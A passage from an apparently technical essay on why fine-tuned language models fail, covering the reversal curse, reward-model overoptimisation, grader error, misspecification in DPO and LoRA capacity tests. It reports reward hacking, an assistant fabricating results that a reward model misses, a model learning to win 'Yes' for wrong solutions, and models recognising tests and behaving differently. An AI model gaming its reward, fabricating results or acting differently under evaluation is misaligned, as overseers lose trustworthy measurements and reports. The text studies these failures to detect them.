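The usual remedies did not improve reversed accuracy. Larger models did no better, from 350 million weights to 175 billion. Reversed accuracy stayed near zero in a sweep over learning rates and batch sizes on the smallest model, and in a sweep on Llama-7b, a model from a different family. Training the smallest model on a larger set of 40,000 documents of the same kind raised its accuracy to 99.9% on names in the trained order, but its reversed accuracy stayed at 0.0%.

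The experiment gives a good reason to doubt that this type of model is unable to store a fact that works in both directions. To answer a reversed question about Daphne Barrington, the model has to produce a name from a description, and it did this for 96.7% of prompts about the people whose descriptions had come first in training. So some setting of the weights gives the required answers, at least for a few dozen facts, but training on name-first sentences didn't lead to it. GPT-3 could also reverse a fact placed in the prompt, and nearly every size of the model scored 100% on that test. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the cause is short-sighted training. An update on "A is B" raises the probability of B after A, but the loss doesn't depend on whether the model will later have to produce A after B.

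Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested a data remedy on the same celebrities with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model had to choose the right name from four, so guessing would score 25%. After plain fine-tuning, it scored near zero because it always chose names that had been the answers in training. With the whole training set in its prompt, its score was nearly perfect.

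The team then used that second ability to improve the first. They prompted a language model to rephrase each training sentence, including in reverse, and to infer what followed from each document when read with all the others. After they added the results to the training set and fine-tuned again, the score on reversals rose to about the level the model had reached with everything in its prompt. The rewriting added no new facts, because the reversed statements already followed from the data, but it stated them explicitly so that the model could be trained on them directly.

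The rewritten set was larger than the original, so this test did not compare equal numbers of examples. The 40,000-document experiment partly addresses this by showing that volume without reversed statements isn't enough. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) come closer to a fair comparison in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*. They trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models given ordinary training with the same amount of computation.

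Berglund and colleagues had reported that data augmentation didn't help, but their paraphrases varied the wording and never the order. The later rewrites included the missing order. Variety helps only if it includes the kind of case the model gets wrong, so a team that tries one form of variety and sees no gain hasn't ruled out missing cases.

The rewriting also had limits. Lampinen and colleagues built a larger test from 2,200 short articles about 110 categories with nonsense names. Rewriting improved reversals and chains of inference in both the standard model and a smaller one, but it helped much less with categories for which training gave only a single fact. Missing cases don't always cause failure. Plain fine-tuning did somewhat better than chance on reversals in this test, perhaps because other statements in the articles pointed to the same answers. In a preliminary experiment with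 invented rules for transforming formulas, models did about as well on combinations of rules they hadn't seen as on those they had. All of these tests used Gemini models and mostly artificial words, so the effect sizes may not carry over to other settings.

There is also evidence that the failure can be repaired by changing the training objective instead of the data. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model pretrained with a different objective. Asked to describe people whose descriptions had come before their names in training, GLM scored about 80% and Llama scored 0%. The two models differ in other ways, but changing Llama's fine-tuning objective added about 70 points to its score. Adding reversed sentences makes the training loss depend on the reversed question, and so does scoring the prediction in both directions. The original fault was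 that the loss did not match the target. The wider dispute over whether supervised fine-tuning generalises at all depends on similar confusions between a method and its data.

### When the score is wrong

In the reversal curse, the training examples never included the missing behaviour, whereas a wrong score trains the model towards a different behaviour. A training reward that keeps rising while the intended behaviour gets worse is a sign of a wrong score. An ordinary held-out set won't reveal this if the same scorer is used, because the reward rises there too.

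Suppose that early in training the assistant makes up results in 20% of cases and the reward model detects three-quarters of them, so the measured failure rate is 15%. Training then favours the fabrications that the reward model misses. Later, the assistant makes up results in 25% of cases, but the reward model detects only a fifth of them. The measured rate has fallen to 5% while the true rate has risen. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives the general reason. At first, a high reward goes with real quality, but strong optimisation then moves the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score.

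Gao and colleagues measured the effect by letting a reward model with 6 billion weights stand in for human judges. This "gold" scorer labelled pairs of responses, and smaller proxy reward models learned from its labels. As the team optimised a language model against a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, which draws n responses and keeps the one the proxy rates highest, the gold score followed

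R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The team settled on the formula with n up to 1,000, then tested it successfully with n up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve with log d in place of the last d.

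Changes to the language model did little to prevent this. With the same proxy, language models of 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights reached their peaks at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. A KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. A larger proxy helped, as did training it on more comparisons. A wrong score can therefore come from a shortage of data for training the proxy, rather than the assistant.

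Aouad and colleagues have since worked out how much optimisation a given number of comparisons can support. In a simplified model in which the quality of responses follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes the logarithm, moving further from the starting model can't raise the limit, and extra optimisation can only exploit the proxy's errors. Ten times as many comparisons therefore justify only about 2.3 more units of K. The experiments used a gold scorer with 70 billion weights and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and they supported the predicted dependence on M. The gold scorer is itself a model, so these results show how far a proxy departs from it, not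 how far either departs from people's judgements.

Reinforcement learning runs in 2026 still show the pattern. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned reward when an evaluator, in this case the model itself, judged its solutions correct. Reasoning accuracy improved at first, but in a much longer run it dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to get a "Yes" for wrong solutions. Giving the evaluator the true answers for as few as 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Preference training has the same weakness even though it has no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted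 DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judged quality. In those experiments smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length, so limited capacity may make a wrong score more harmful.

The company should run the direct check at several points during training and plot the results beside the reward. If the two diverge, the last checkpoint before that is usually the best one available, and the scorer needs improving before any further training.

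### How the check itself can mislead

Leakage between training and test cases can hide a shortage of examples. Suppose the company's 5,000 examples come from 250 real incidents, each rewritten 20 times. If it holds out a random tenth, virtually every held-out case will have other versions of the same incident in the training set. The held-out failure rate will then be close to the training rate, and the jump in failures will appear only in real use. The company would conclude that it lacked certain kinds of case when it lacked incidents. It should hold out whole incidents, as the InstructGPT team held out whole users. The 96.7% in the reversal experiments calls for the same caution, because it measured performance on new questions about facts the model had seen, not knowledge of new facts.

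Graders also make mistakes. If a grader misses 10% of fabrications and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, it will report a true fabrication rate of t as 0.9t + 0.05(1 − t). The assistant's 12% becomes 15.2% and its 20% becomes 22%, so a gap of 8 points shrinks to 6.8. The company can estimate both error rates by having people grade a sample, then use them to correct the measured rates. That correction fails if the grader's error rates vary with the kind of case. A plausible number invented to fill a truncated table is harder to spot than one invented after an error message, so the grader may miss the most fabrications in the kinds of case where the assistant fabricates most often. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own counts of cheating by AI models as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some instances.

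Small test sets also add uncertainty. If the assistant fabricates in 40 of 200 cases, the estimate is 20%, with a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8/200), or 2.8 points. The 95% interval runs from about 14.5% to 25.5%. The difference between 12% and 20%, each measured on 200 separate cases, is 8 points, give or take 7, which barely excludes zero. To bring that margin down to 2 points, the company would need about 2,550 cases in each set. Estimates for a single kind of failure are even less certain. If a fifth of the 200 held-out cases are silent failures, the 40% rate among them rests on 40 cases and could be off by 15 points either way. It is better to collect extra silent failures deliberately and reweight the results afterwards. Verma gives an example in which a comparison on 36 cases ranked models in a different order from a comparison on 500. Test cases from one incident also carry less information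 than the same number from separate incidents, so these intervals are too narrow for a test set with many rewrites of the same incidents.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic has seen its own models do this in some scenarios, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. More broadly, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In the technical report behind that account, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

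A model can suspect that it is being tested without acting on the suspicion. Anthropic's audits of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 looked for internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct a measured failure rate for the effect. These results come from some of the most capable models available, and a smaller model with an adapter may be much less likely to notice a test.

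If the company's assistant did behave better in tests, the four measurements would give a misleading pattern. The held-out cases are constructed, so their failure rate would be too low, while logs of real use would show the true rate. This gap would look like the result of missing cases, but collecting more varied examples might not close it. To tell the two causes apart, the company can compare constructed and logged failures of the same kind. If the assistant fabricates in 40% of constructed silent failures and 55% of logged ones, a different mix of cases can't explain the gap. The company can then remove obvious signs of a test from the constructed cases, such as placeholder file names and implausibly tidy data, and run them again. A rise towards 55% would suggest that the assistant had been reacting to those signs, or at least that the old cases were too artificial to stand in for real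 ones. No change would be weaker evidence that it hadn't recognised the tests, because it might have relied on other signs. According to Kumari, Anthropic accepts that its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

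## What training settles on when the class does not contain the target

A target is realisable if some setting of the trainable weights would produce the intended behaviour. If no setting would, the hypothesis class is misspecified for that target. Training still returns a model, and with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, that model is f_H, the member of the class with the lowest average loss. That average depends on how often each kind of case occurs, so changing the mix of cases can change which member has the lowest loss.

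Suppose no setting of the assistant's rank-8 adapter can distinguish a silent failure from a successful call, because both return normal-looking output. Training can then only adjust a single rate at which the assistant reports normal-looking outputs as failures. If a tenth of these outputs in the training data are silent failures, the log-probability loss is lowest at a rate of 10%. The assistant then presents 90% of silent failures as real results and reports 10% of successful calls as failures. If the company adds silent failures until they make up half of these cases, the best rate becomes 50%. Fabrication on silent failures falls from 90% to 50%, which looks like an improvement from better data, but the assistant now also reports half of its successful calls as failures. A larger class that could distinguish the two cases would handle both correctly under either mix.

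Statisticians call the closest member of the class a projection of the target. For example, when a straight line is fitted to the curve x² by least squares, the result is x − 1/6 if the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 3x − 13/6 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2. More data from either range makes the estimate of that range's line more precise, but no single line fits both ranges. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for kernel ridge regression, a method that can fit much more flexible curves. As the data grow, the fitted curve approaches the closest member of the class under whatever weights the training gave to the examples. If the class contains the true curve, the true curve is the closest member under any weights. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You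 Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that, for a large set of problems where the class contains the target, ordinary training on the original data is as good as any method, up to a constant factor, even when the model will face a different mix of cases.

### The implicit reward in DPO

Preference training provides a case small enough to work by hand. Under the KL penalty, as described earlier, the best possible model gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). DPO uses this relation in reverse. Any model π is the best possible model for some reward, which up to a constant for each prompt is

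r̂(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

This is the model's implicit reward. DPO assumes that a person prefers response y to response y′ with probability σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The constant cancels in the subtraction. Training adjusts the weights until the implicit reward predicts the recorded preferences as well as it can.

The derivation takes for granted that the class contains every possible distribution over responses. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, drop that assumption. They show that, with enough data to average out chance, DPO returns the member of the class that minimises

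Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p*(y, y′) ‖ p̂(y, y′))

The sum runs over pairs of responses to the same prompt. n is the number of times that pair is compared in the data, p* is the true probability that a person prefers y to y′, and p̂ is the probability predicted by the implicit reward. If some member of the class predicts all these probabilities correctly, every term is zero for that member and the counts do not matter. Otherwise the model must get some comparisons wrong, and the counts determine which errors add most to the sum.

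The older two-stage method can avoid this. It fits a reward model to the comparisons before the language model's limits have any effect. If the reward model's class contains the true reward and the comparisons cover the responses, unlimited data recover that reward regardless of the counts. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model towards the highest penalised reward it can reach. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this second stage, done exactly, cannot reduce the average reward below its starting value.

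### Three responses and one adjustable number

Gopalan and colleagues' example has one prompt and three responses, with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has one trainable number, t, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It starts at t = 0, where each response has a probability of one third and the mean reward is 2. Raising t makes response 1 more likely and response 2 less likely, and lowering it does the opposite. Response 3 has the lowest reward, but no value of t makes both of the other responses more likely than it.

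The differences in implicit reward are βt between responses 1 and 3, 2βt between 1 and 2, and −βt between 2 and 3. The true differences are 1, −1 and 2. With β = 10, matching them one at a time requires t = 0.1, t = −0.05 and t = −0.2, so the result depends on which pair dominates the data:

| Training data | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Mean reward | Mean reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
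| None (starting model) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Almost all 1 against 3 | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 1.97 | 1.94 |
| Almost all 1 against 2 | 31.7% | 35.0% | 33.3% | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Almost all 2 against 3 | 26.9% | 40.2% | 32.9% | 2.07 | 1.94 |

When most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, training makes the best response less likely and lowers the mean reward below its starting value. This can happen even with unlimited labels from people whose preferences follow the true rewards, and an optimiser that finds the exact minimum of the loss. Comparisons between responses 2 and 3 instead raise the mean reward, but they push the model so far from its starting point that the penalty outweighs the gain.

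Two-stage training with an accurate reward model would settle at about t = −0.05 for any mix of pairs. Comparing responses 1 and 2 gives the same result, because changing t does little except shift probability between them.

With a second trainable number, the model's probabilities are proportional to e^u, e^v and 1, and the differences in implicit reward become βu, β(u − v) and βv. Setting u = 0.1 and v = 0.2 matches all three true differences. The model then gives the responses probabilities of 33.2%, 36.7% and 30.1%, for a mean reward of 2.07, or 2.03 after the penalty. The result is the same whether a pair supplies 1% of the comparisons or 98%. The data still have to connect all three responses, since comparisons of 1 against 3 alone would leave v undetermined. With a finite sample, a rare pair would also make the estimates noisier, but this estimation error shrinks as the data grow.

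### A capacity fault that looks like a data fault

Changing the mix of comparisons raised the mean reward from 1.97 to 2.02, but the mix mattered only because the class was too small, and adding the second parameter raised the reward more. A team that saw the gain from the new mix would probably blame the original data, and would be right in the sense that the new mix helped. The test for missing variety in the previous section has the same weakness. If varied examples improve the assistant in real use, the old set may have lacked those cases, or the adapter may be too small for all the cases and the new mix may have moved its errors somewhere less visible.

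Scoring each kind of case separately helps distinguish limited capacity from missing cases. If every kind has plenty of examples and one improves only as another gets worse, the class may be unable to fit both, as with the assistant that reported failures at a single rate. If results improve on the added cases and hold steady on the old ones, missing cases are the more likely explanation. A more direct test is to train a larger class on both mixes. If capacity was the cause, the difference in results between the mixes should shrink.

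An overall held-out score can favour the worse model here. Gopalan and colleagues ran their example with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, which gave t = 0.40 and a mean reward of 1.90. (These runs correspond to β = 1, so the movements are larger than in the table.) That model ranks responses 1 and 3 correctly and the other two pairs incorrectly, so it orders 83% of held-out comparisons with the same mix correctly. With ten comparisons of each pair, t was −0.43 and the mean reward was 2.17. This model is much better, but it ranks responses 1 and 3 incorrectly, so it is right on only 67% of comparisons drawn from its own mix.

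A good DPO loss can also accompany bad behaviour for a reason unrelated to capacity. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that DPO can lower its loss while the model still prefers the response people rejected, because the loss measures improvement over the reference model. In the earlier KL penalty example, if the reference model had been 20 times as likely to make up a result as to report the failure, the best possible model would still make up results 73% of the time. This is again target mismatch, so a larger adapter would not help.

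### From one number to billions of weights

Strictly speaking, the class of any real language model is misspecified. A model with eight billion weights has far fewer weights than there are possible responses of even ten tokens, so it cannot set the reward of every response independently. But this comparison doesn't measure how far the closest member of the class is from the target, and for a small change in behaviour the distance may be negligible. Gopalan and colleagues' analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the model close enough to its starting point for a linear approximation to hold.

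Experiments with larger networks suggest that the mix of data may not always matter so much. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs while weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. The weights had a strong effect early on, but after enough passes through the data the networks classified similar shares of images as dogs whatever the weights. The language model BERT behaved the same way when they fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases. These networks could fit every training example, so they did not have to fit some at the expense of others. Stopping training early or penalising large network parameters restored some of the class weights' effect.

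Fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through the data, so the result can depend on the data mix even when the class contains the target, because training has not had time to fit the rarer cases. A team that sees this dependence should check that it persists with longer training before blaming capacity.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) give direct evidence in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* that a restricted class can change which method works better. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large (774 million weights) to give harmless answers, and treated an existing reward model as the true reward. When they froze the first half of the language model's blocks but let two-stage training use the true reward, two-stage training beat an online version of DPO. When they instead left the whole language model trainable and weakened the reward model, DPO won. Both results match their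 theory, but the model is small by current standards and each experiment had only three random seeds.

The same paper explains why the language model may run out of capacity before a reward model of equal size does. A reward model only has to score a finished response, but a language model has to set the probability of each token, and the right probability depends on how well the reference model's likely continuations would score. A simple reward can therefore produce a complicated target for the language model.

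Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of every training response. During training, the offsets can account for preferences that the class cannot express, and the finished model does not include them. In the three-response example, the offsets for responses 1 and 2 must be equal, while the one for response 3 is free. With β = 10, setting t = −0.05 and making the shared offset 1.5 higher than the one for response 3 reproduces all three true differences exactly. The result no longer depends on the mix of pairs, and t takes the same value as in two-stage training. The offsets do not enlarge the class, so the mean reward is 2.02, below the 2.07 that a second parameter allows.

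The language model Llama 3.1 8B initially answered 25.4% of questions correctly on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. After training on UltraFeedback, a general collection of preferences, it scored 27.1% with ordinary DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. DPO made the model worse in some subjects. Accuracy in law, for example, fell from 27.3% to 23.6% with DPO but rose to 34.5% with AuxDPO. The gap between the methods was smaller when training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, with DPO scoring 46.6% and AuxDPO 52.0%. On one test with Llama 3.2 1B, another variant of DPO called IPO did better than AuxDPO.

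It is less certain that AuxDPO helped by correcting misspecification. Its lead over DPO was especially large when only the last block of the model, or a rank-4 adapter in that block, could change, which supports that explanation. However, the main results used full fine-tuning, where limited capacity should have mattered least. The theory also requires that the offsets, each multiplied by the gradient of its response's log-probability, sum to zero. In the example, responses 1 and 2 have opposite gradients, so equal offsets cancel. With billions of weights and far fewer training responses, the gradients are probably linearly independent, in which case only offsets of zero meet the condition exactly. The version for large models only penalises departures from the condition and adds a term that keeps the offsets away from zero. Some of the benefit may come from the slack this gives to individual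 examples.

Poor generalisation is another possible cause of DPO's difficulties. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared implicit reward models with ordinary ones that used the same language model, data and loss. The implicit ones relied more on superficial features of individual tokens and did worse on unfamiliar data. This weakness would also produce a large gap between DPO and its rivals on MMLU-Pro after training on UltraFeedback.

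*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under idealised conditions, DPO and two-stage training have the same solution if the reward model and the language model can express the same rewards. Swamy and colleagues then compared the methods under close to those conditions in a summarisation task, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser for both. Training on fresh responses ranked by a reward model still gave better summaries than DPO on the original pairs, a gap that is hard to explain by a difference in capacity. Their preferred explanation is that the rule for judging a summary is simpler than the rule for writing one, so a model can learn it from fewer examples. If so, DPO's disadvantage in this task is mainly estimation error. A team that sees two-stage training beat DPO on its own data therefore cannot conclude that its model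 is too small.

### Imitating an expert outside the class

Supervised fine-tuning has a form of this problem when the demonstrators can do things the model cannot. Suppose they check each table against a ledger that the assistant never sees, then report the table's contents if it is complete and a failure if it isn't. The assistant cannot reproduce that decision. Training can only teach it to report failures about as often as the demonstrators did for similar-looking tables, and it may also learn to write that it has checked the ledger.

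*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples, both from robotics: self-driving cars that cannot read the hand gestures a human driver responds to, and robots whose bodies cannot follow human movements. The paper studies methods that speed up learning by starting practice from situations in the expert's demonstrations. Those are the right places to practise if the learner can match the expert, but otherwise much of the practice may be useless. For example, a humanoid robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point.

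They propose adding situations that a good policy within the learner's class would reach, for instance from the records of less skilled robots. They prove that this improves their method to the extent that the added situations cover those the best achievable policy would visit, and experiments on simulated control tasks supported this. Better demonstrations can therefore be worse training data for a limited model, so for the assistant, demonstrations that use only the tool's output might work better than those of an expert with a ledger.

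When the class does not contain the target, minimising the usual training loss can select a poor model even though a good one is available. Suppose the class has two models, each meant to reproduce one correct response per prompt. Model A is perfect on 999 prompts in 1,000, but on the remaining one it gives every correct token a probability of 1/e. Model B gets the first token wrong half the time on every prompt and is otherwise perfect. Averaged over prompts, A's loss is 0.001 times the response length in tokens, while B's is log 2, or about 0.69, at any length. For responses of 200 tokens, A has the lower loss, at 0.2. For responses of 1,000 tokens, A's loss is 1.0, so training selects B, which fails on half of all responses instead of one in 1,000.

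*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the error of next-token training can get when the class does not contain the target. The error is the squared Hellinger distance between the model's distribution over whole responses and the true one, which is zero when the two agree. If the class contains the target, the error shrinks as the number of examples grows, and its bound does not depend on response length. If the best member of the class has an error of ε², training can return a model with an error on the order of ε²H, up to the maximum possible distance, where H is the response length in tokens, and more data do not help. With ε² = 0.001 and H = 200, that error is roughly 0.2, ignoring constants.

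The data contain enough information to do better. Rohatgi and colleagues describe an estimator that compares whole responses and whose error stays within a constant factor of the best member's at any length, but it takes too much computation to run on large models. They also prove that no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can avoid the growth with H in every case. That proof uses a class whose best member is only 2^(−H) away from the target, so it does not show how much this affects ordinary fine-tuning. For the assistant, a fabrication rate that rises with the length of its reports would be consistent with this explanation, but longer reports also usually describe harder calls. The company could ask for short and long reports on the same failed calls to separate the effects of length and difficulty.

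## Enlarging the adapter or the model

If the assistant's adapter is too small, a larger one should be able to do better. The company can test this in five steps:

1. Train the present adapter on a few dozen demonstrations of the target behaviour until the loss is close to zero.
2. Raise the rank in the same layers, for example from 8 to 16, 32, 64 and 128.
3. Add adapters to the layers that had none.
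4. Switch to full fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tune a larger model of the same family.

The best adapter of a given rank is at least as good as any adapter of that rank that training finds. If a trained rank-8 adapter fabricates in only 3% of new cases, the best rank-8 adapter fabricates in 3% or fewer, apart from sampling error. If the trained adapter fabricates in 12%, the rate for the best one might be 12%, 3% or 1%. More runs that end at 12% make it more plausible that rank 8 has too little capacity, but they can't prove it.

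In steps 2 to 4, each class contains the previous one, so the lowest possible training loss cannot rise. If the larger set-up still ends with a higher training loss, training missed an available solution, which is an optimisation error. The company should record failures on both training and held-out cases at every step. If a larger adapter fails less often on training cases but more often on held-out cases, it probably has too few training examples for its size.

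| Change | If failures fall | If failures stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a few demonstrations | The adapter can produce those responses to those prompts | A bad learning rate, contradictory examples or a real limit |
| Higher rank | The rank was too low, or the larger adapter is easier to train | Rank is probably not the limit, if each rank had its own learning rate and a long enough run |
| More layers | The adapter lacked the right layers, or learned slowly in the ones it had | The choice of layers is probably not the limit |
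| Full fine-tuning | The adapter was too small, or harder to train | The adapter is probably not the limit, though the model may be |
| Larger model | More capacity, more knowledge, a better start or easier training | Data or the training score are more likely causes than size |

### Fitting a few demonstrations

For the first test, the company might choose 50 demonstrations, mostly of silent failures, and read them to remove contradictions. It would then switch off the KL penalty and anything else that limits how far the weights can change, and train for many passes at several learning rates. Afterwards it would have the model reply to the same 50 prompts, because the average loss can be low even when one token is badly wrong.

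Most adapters should pass, because they have far more capacity than 50 demonstrations need. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured that capacity by training adapters on random tokens. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn uniformly from 2,048 possibilities, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits of information. Random tokens follow no predictable rule, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode a sequence must come from memorisation. A rank-1 adapter with 550,000 weights, attached to the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, stored 98% of the information in 800 of these sequences. Across their main LoRA experiments on a tiny model and on Qwen2.5, adapters held roughly 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight.

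Ordinary fine-tuning text carries about one bit per token, by the estimate in Thinking Machines' study. At that rate, fifty replies of 200 tokens would hold 10,000 bits, and all 5,000 of the company's examples would hold about a million. A rank-8 adapter on every layer of an 8-billion-weight model has roughly 24 million weights, enough for 48 million bits at 2 bits each. Like the papaya predictor, the adapter could memorise the training set, with room for many more copies, and still have no general way of spotting a silent failure.

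A control can show how much of the fit is memorisation. The company trains the adapter on the same 50 prompts, but tosses a coin for each to decide whether the demonstration reports a failure or presents a result. If the adapter fits this set as quickly as the real one, its success on the real set is almost no evidence that it learned a rule. Faster learning on the real set would suggest that the examples share a pattern, but only tests on new cases can show that the model applies the right one.

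A failure to fit is more surprising, but it can have several causes. *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models from three families failed to learn about 15% of their training examples even after the loss had settled. The team turned each example into a multiple-choice question and counted it as unlearned if the model chose correctly in fewer than a fifth of repeated attempts. They trace the failures to missing background knowledge, conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining, contradictory examples, forgetting of earlier examples, and too little training on rare or complex patterns. A model might reproduce a training response but still choose the wrong option, so the 15% may partly reflect the change of format.

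Training repeatedly on a small, clean dataset removes some of these causes, but the learning rate may still be an important one. When Tan and colleagues put a rank-3 adapter on the attention layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, it stored nothing measurable at a learning rate of 0.003 but about half a bit per weight at 0.001, although it could represent the same functions in both runs.

They also found a limit that a higher rank might not have fixed efficiently. On a tiny network with random frozen weights, an adapter stored only 0.71 bits per weight. The frozen output layer produced such small numbers that no token could get a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number to scale the outputs raised storage to 3.23 bits per weight. A failed fit can therefore reveal a capacity problem without showing which part of the model to enlarge.

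A team can test whether memory is the limit by varying the number of stored items as well as the adapter's rank. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) reports that at a fixed rank, recall fell as the number of items grew, and that lower ranks began to fail with fewer items. A breaking point that moves with rank is better evidence of limited capacity than one failed run. But this test measures how well a model stores facts, whereas the assistant needs to apply a rule to tool outputs it has never seen.

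### Raising the rank

Thinking Machines ran the rank test on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using an unusually wide range of ranks, from 1 to 512. The supervised experiments used one pass through Tulu3, a collection of instructions and responses, and through part of OpenThoughts3, a collection of worked reasoning. For each rank, the team tried a range of learning rates and plotted the lowest loss any of them reached at each step.

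High-rank adapters and full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve, with the loss falling linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps. Lower-rank adapters followed this curve at first, then fell behind at a step that depended on their rank. Thinking Machines attributes the slowdown to adapters running out of capacity. As evidence, it cites the order in which the ranks fell behind, which a single bad learning rate would not explain.

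However, the low-rank curves did not level off at a distinct floor. They kept improving, only less efficiently, so some of the gap between rank 1 and rank 512 at the end of a run may be loss that the smaller adapter could still remove with more training. The curves therefore don't measure the approximation error, which depends on how good the best rank-1 adapter could be. The higher rank is still the right choice for a company with a fixed budget.

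In the experiments with a 1-billion-weight model, high-rank LoRA performed better than full fine-tuning on one data set and worse on the other. Full fine-tuning can reproduce anything the adapter does, so lower approximation error cannot explain the adapter's better result. Thinking Machines suggests that the results vary randomly between data sets because of differences in training dynamics or generalisation.

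A smaller sweep shows what the company might see with a data set the size of its own. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights on 5,000 examples from each of two business tasks. Loss at rank 8 was 0.006 to 0.010 nats per token higher than at rank 64 (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and loss at rank 32 was at most 0.003 higher. Going from rank 64 to rank 128 lowered the loss by less than 0.001 in three of the four combinations of model and task, and raised it slightly in the fourth. The team used the same learning rate for every rank and did not score these runs on the tasks themselves.

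Even an average difference of a hundredth of a nat could matter, because it could come from a loss 10 nats higher on one token in a thousand, such as the token that determines whether the model reports a silent failure or invents a result. O'Neill and colleagues varied the learning rate and batch size for one model and method, and found that lower loss usually went with better judged performance. They didn't test whether this holds across ranks, so the company should compare fabrication rates directly, separately for silent and openly reported failures.

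### How the learning rate can shift with rank

A sweep over ranks is a poor test if only one rank gets a suitable learning rate. The best learning rate may change with rank, depending on how the software scales the adapter. The formula from the introduction, W′ = W + (α/r)BA, multiplies the adapter's update by α/r. Some teams keep α fixed as they raise the rank r, so the multiplier shrinks. Others raise α in proportion to r, often setting it to 2r, which keeps the multiplier constant.

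Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, worked out what each choice does. Suppose A starts at random values and B at zero, as in standard LoRA. Let η be the learning rate, n the width of the layer and m the multiplier. In their simplified model of training, entries of B reach a size of order η after a few steps, while each of the r values that A passes to B has moved by an amount of order ηn. Adding up the r contributions and applying the multiplier gives a change in the layer's output of order

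m · r · n · η²

Training is stable and efficient when this neither grows nor vanishes as the network gets larger. If m is constant, the learning rate η must fall as 1/√r, so quadrupling the rank r means halving η. If m is proportional to 1/r, the effects of rank cancel and the best learning rate stays about the same. Experiments with language and image models broadly followed both patterns.

Suppose the company sets α to 2r and tunes the learning rate at rank 8. At rank 128, the best learning rate would be about √(128/8) = 4 times lower. If the company keeps the rank-8 rate, the larger adapter trains at about four times its best rate. In some of Chen and colleagues' experiments, twice the best rate was enough to make training diverge. The higher rank would then appear to give no benefit, or even to make results worse. If the company had instead tuned the rate at rank 128 and used it at rank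 8, the smaller adapter would learn too slowly and seem to lack capacity.

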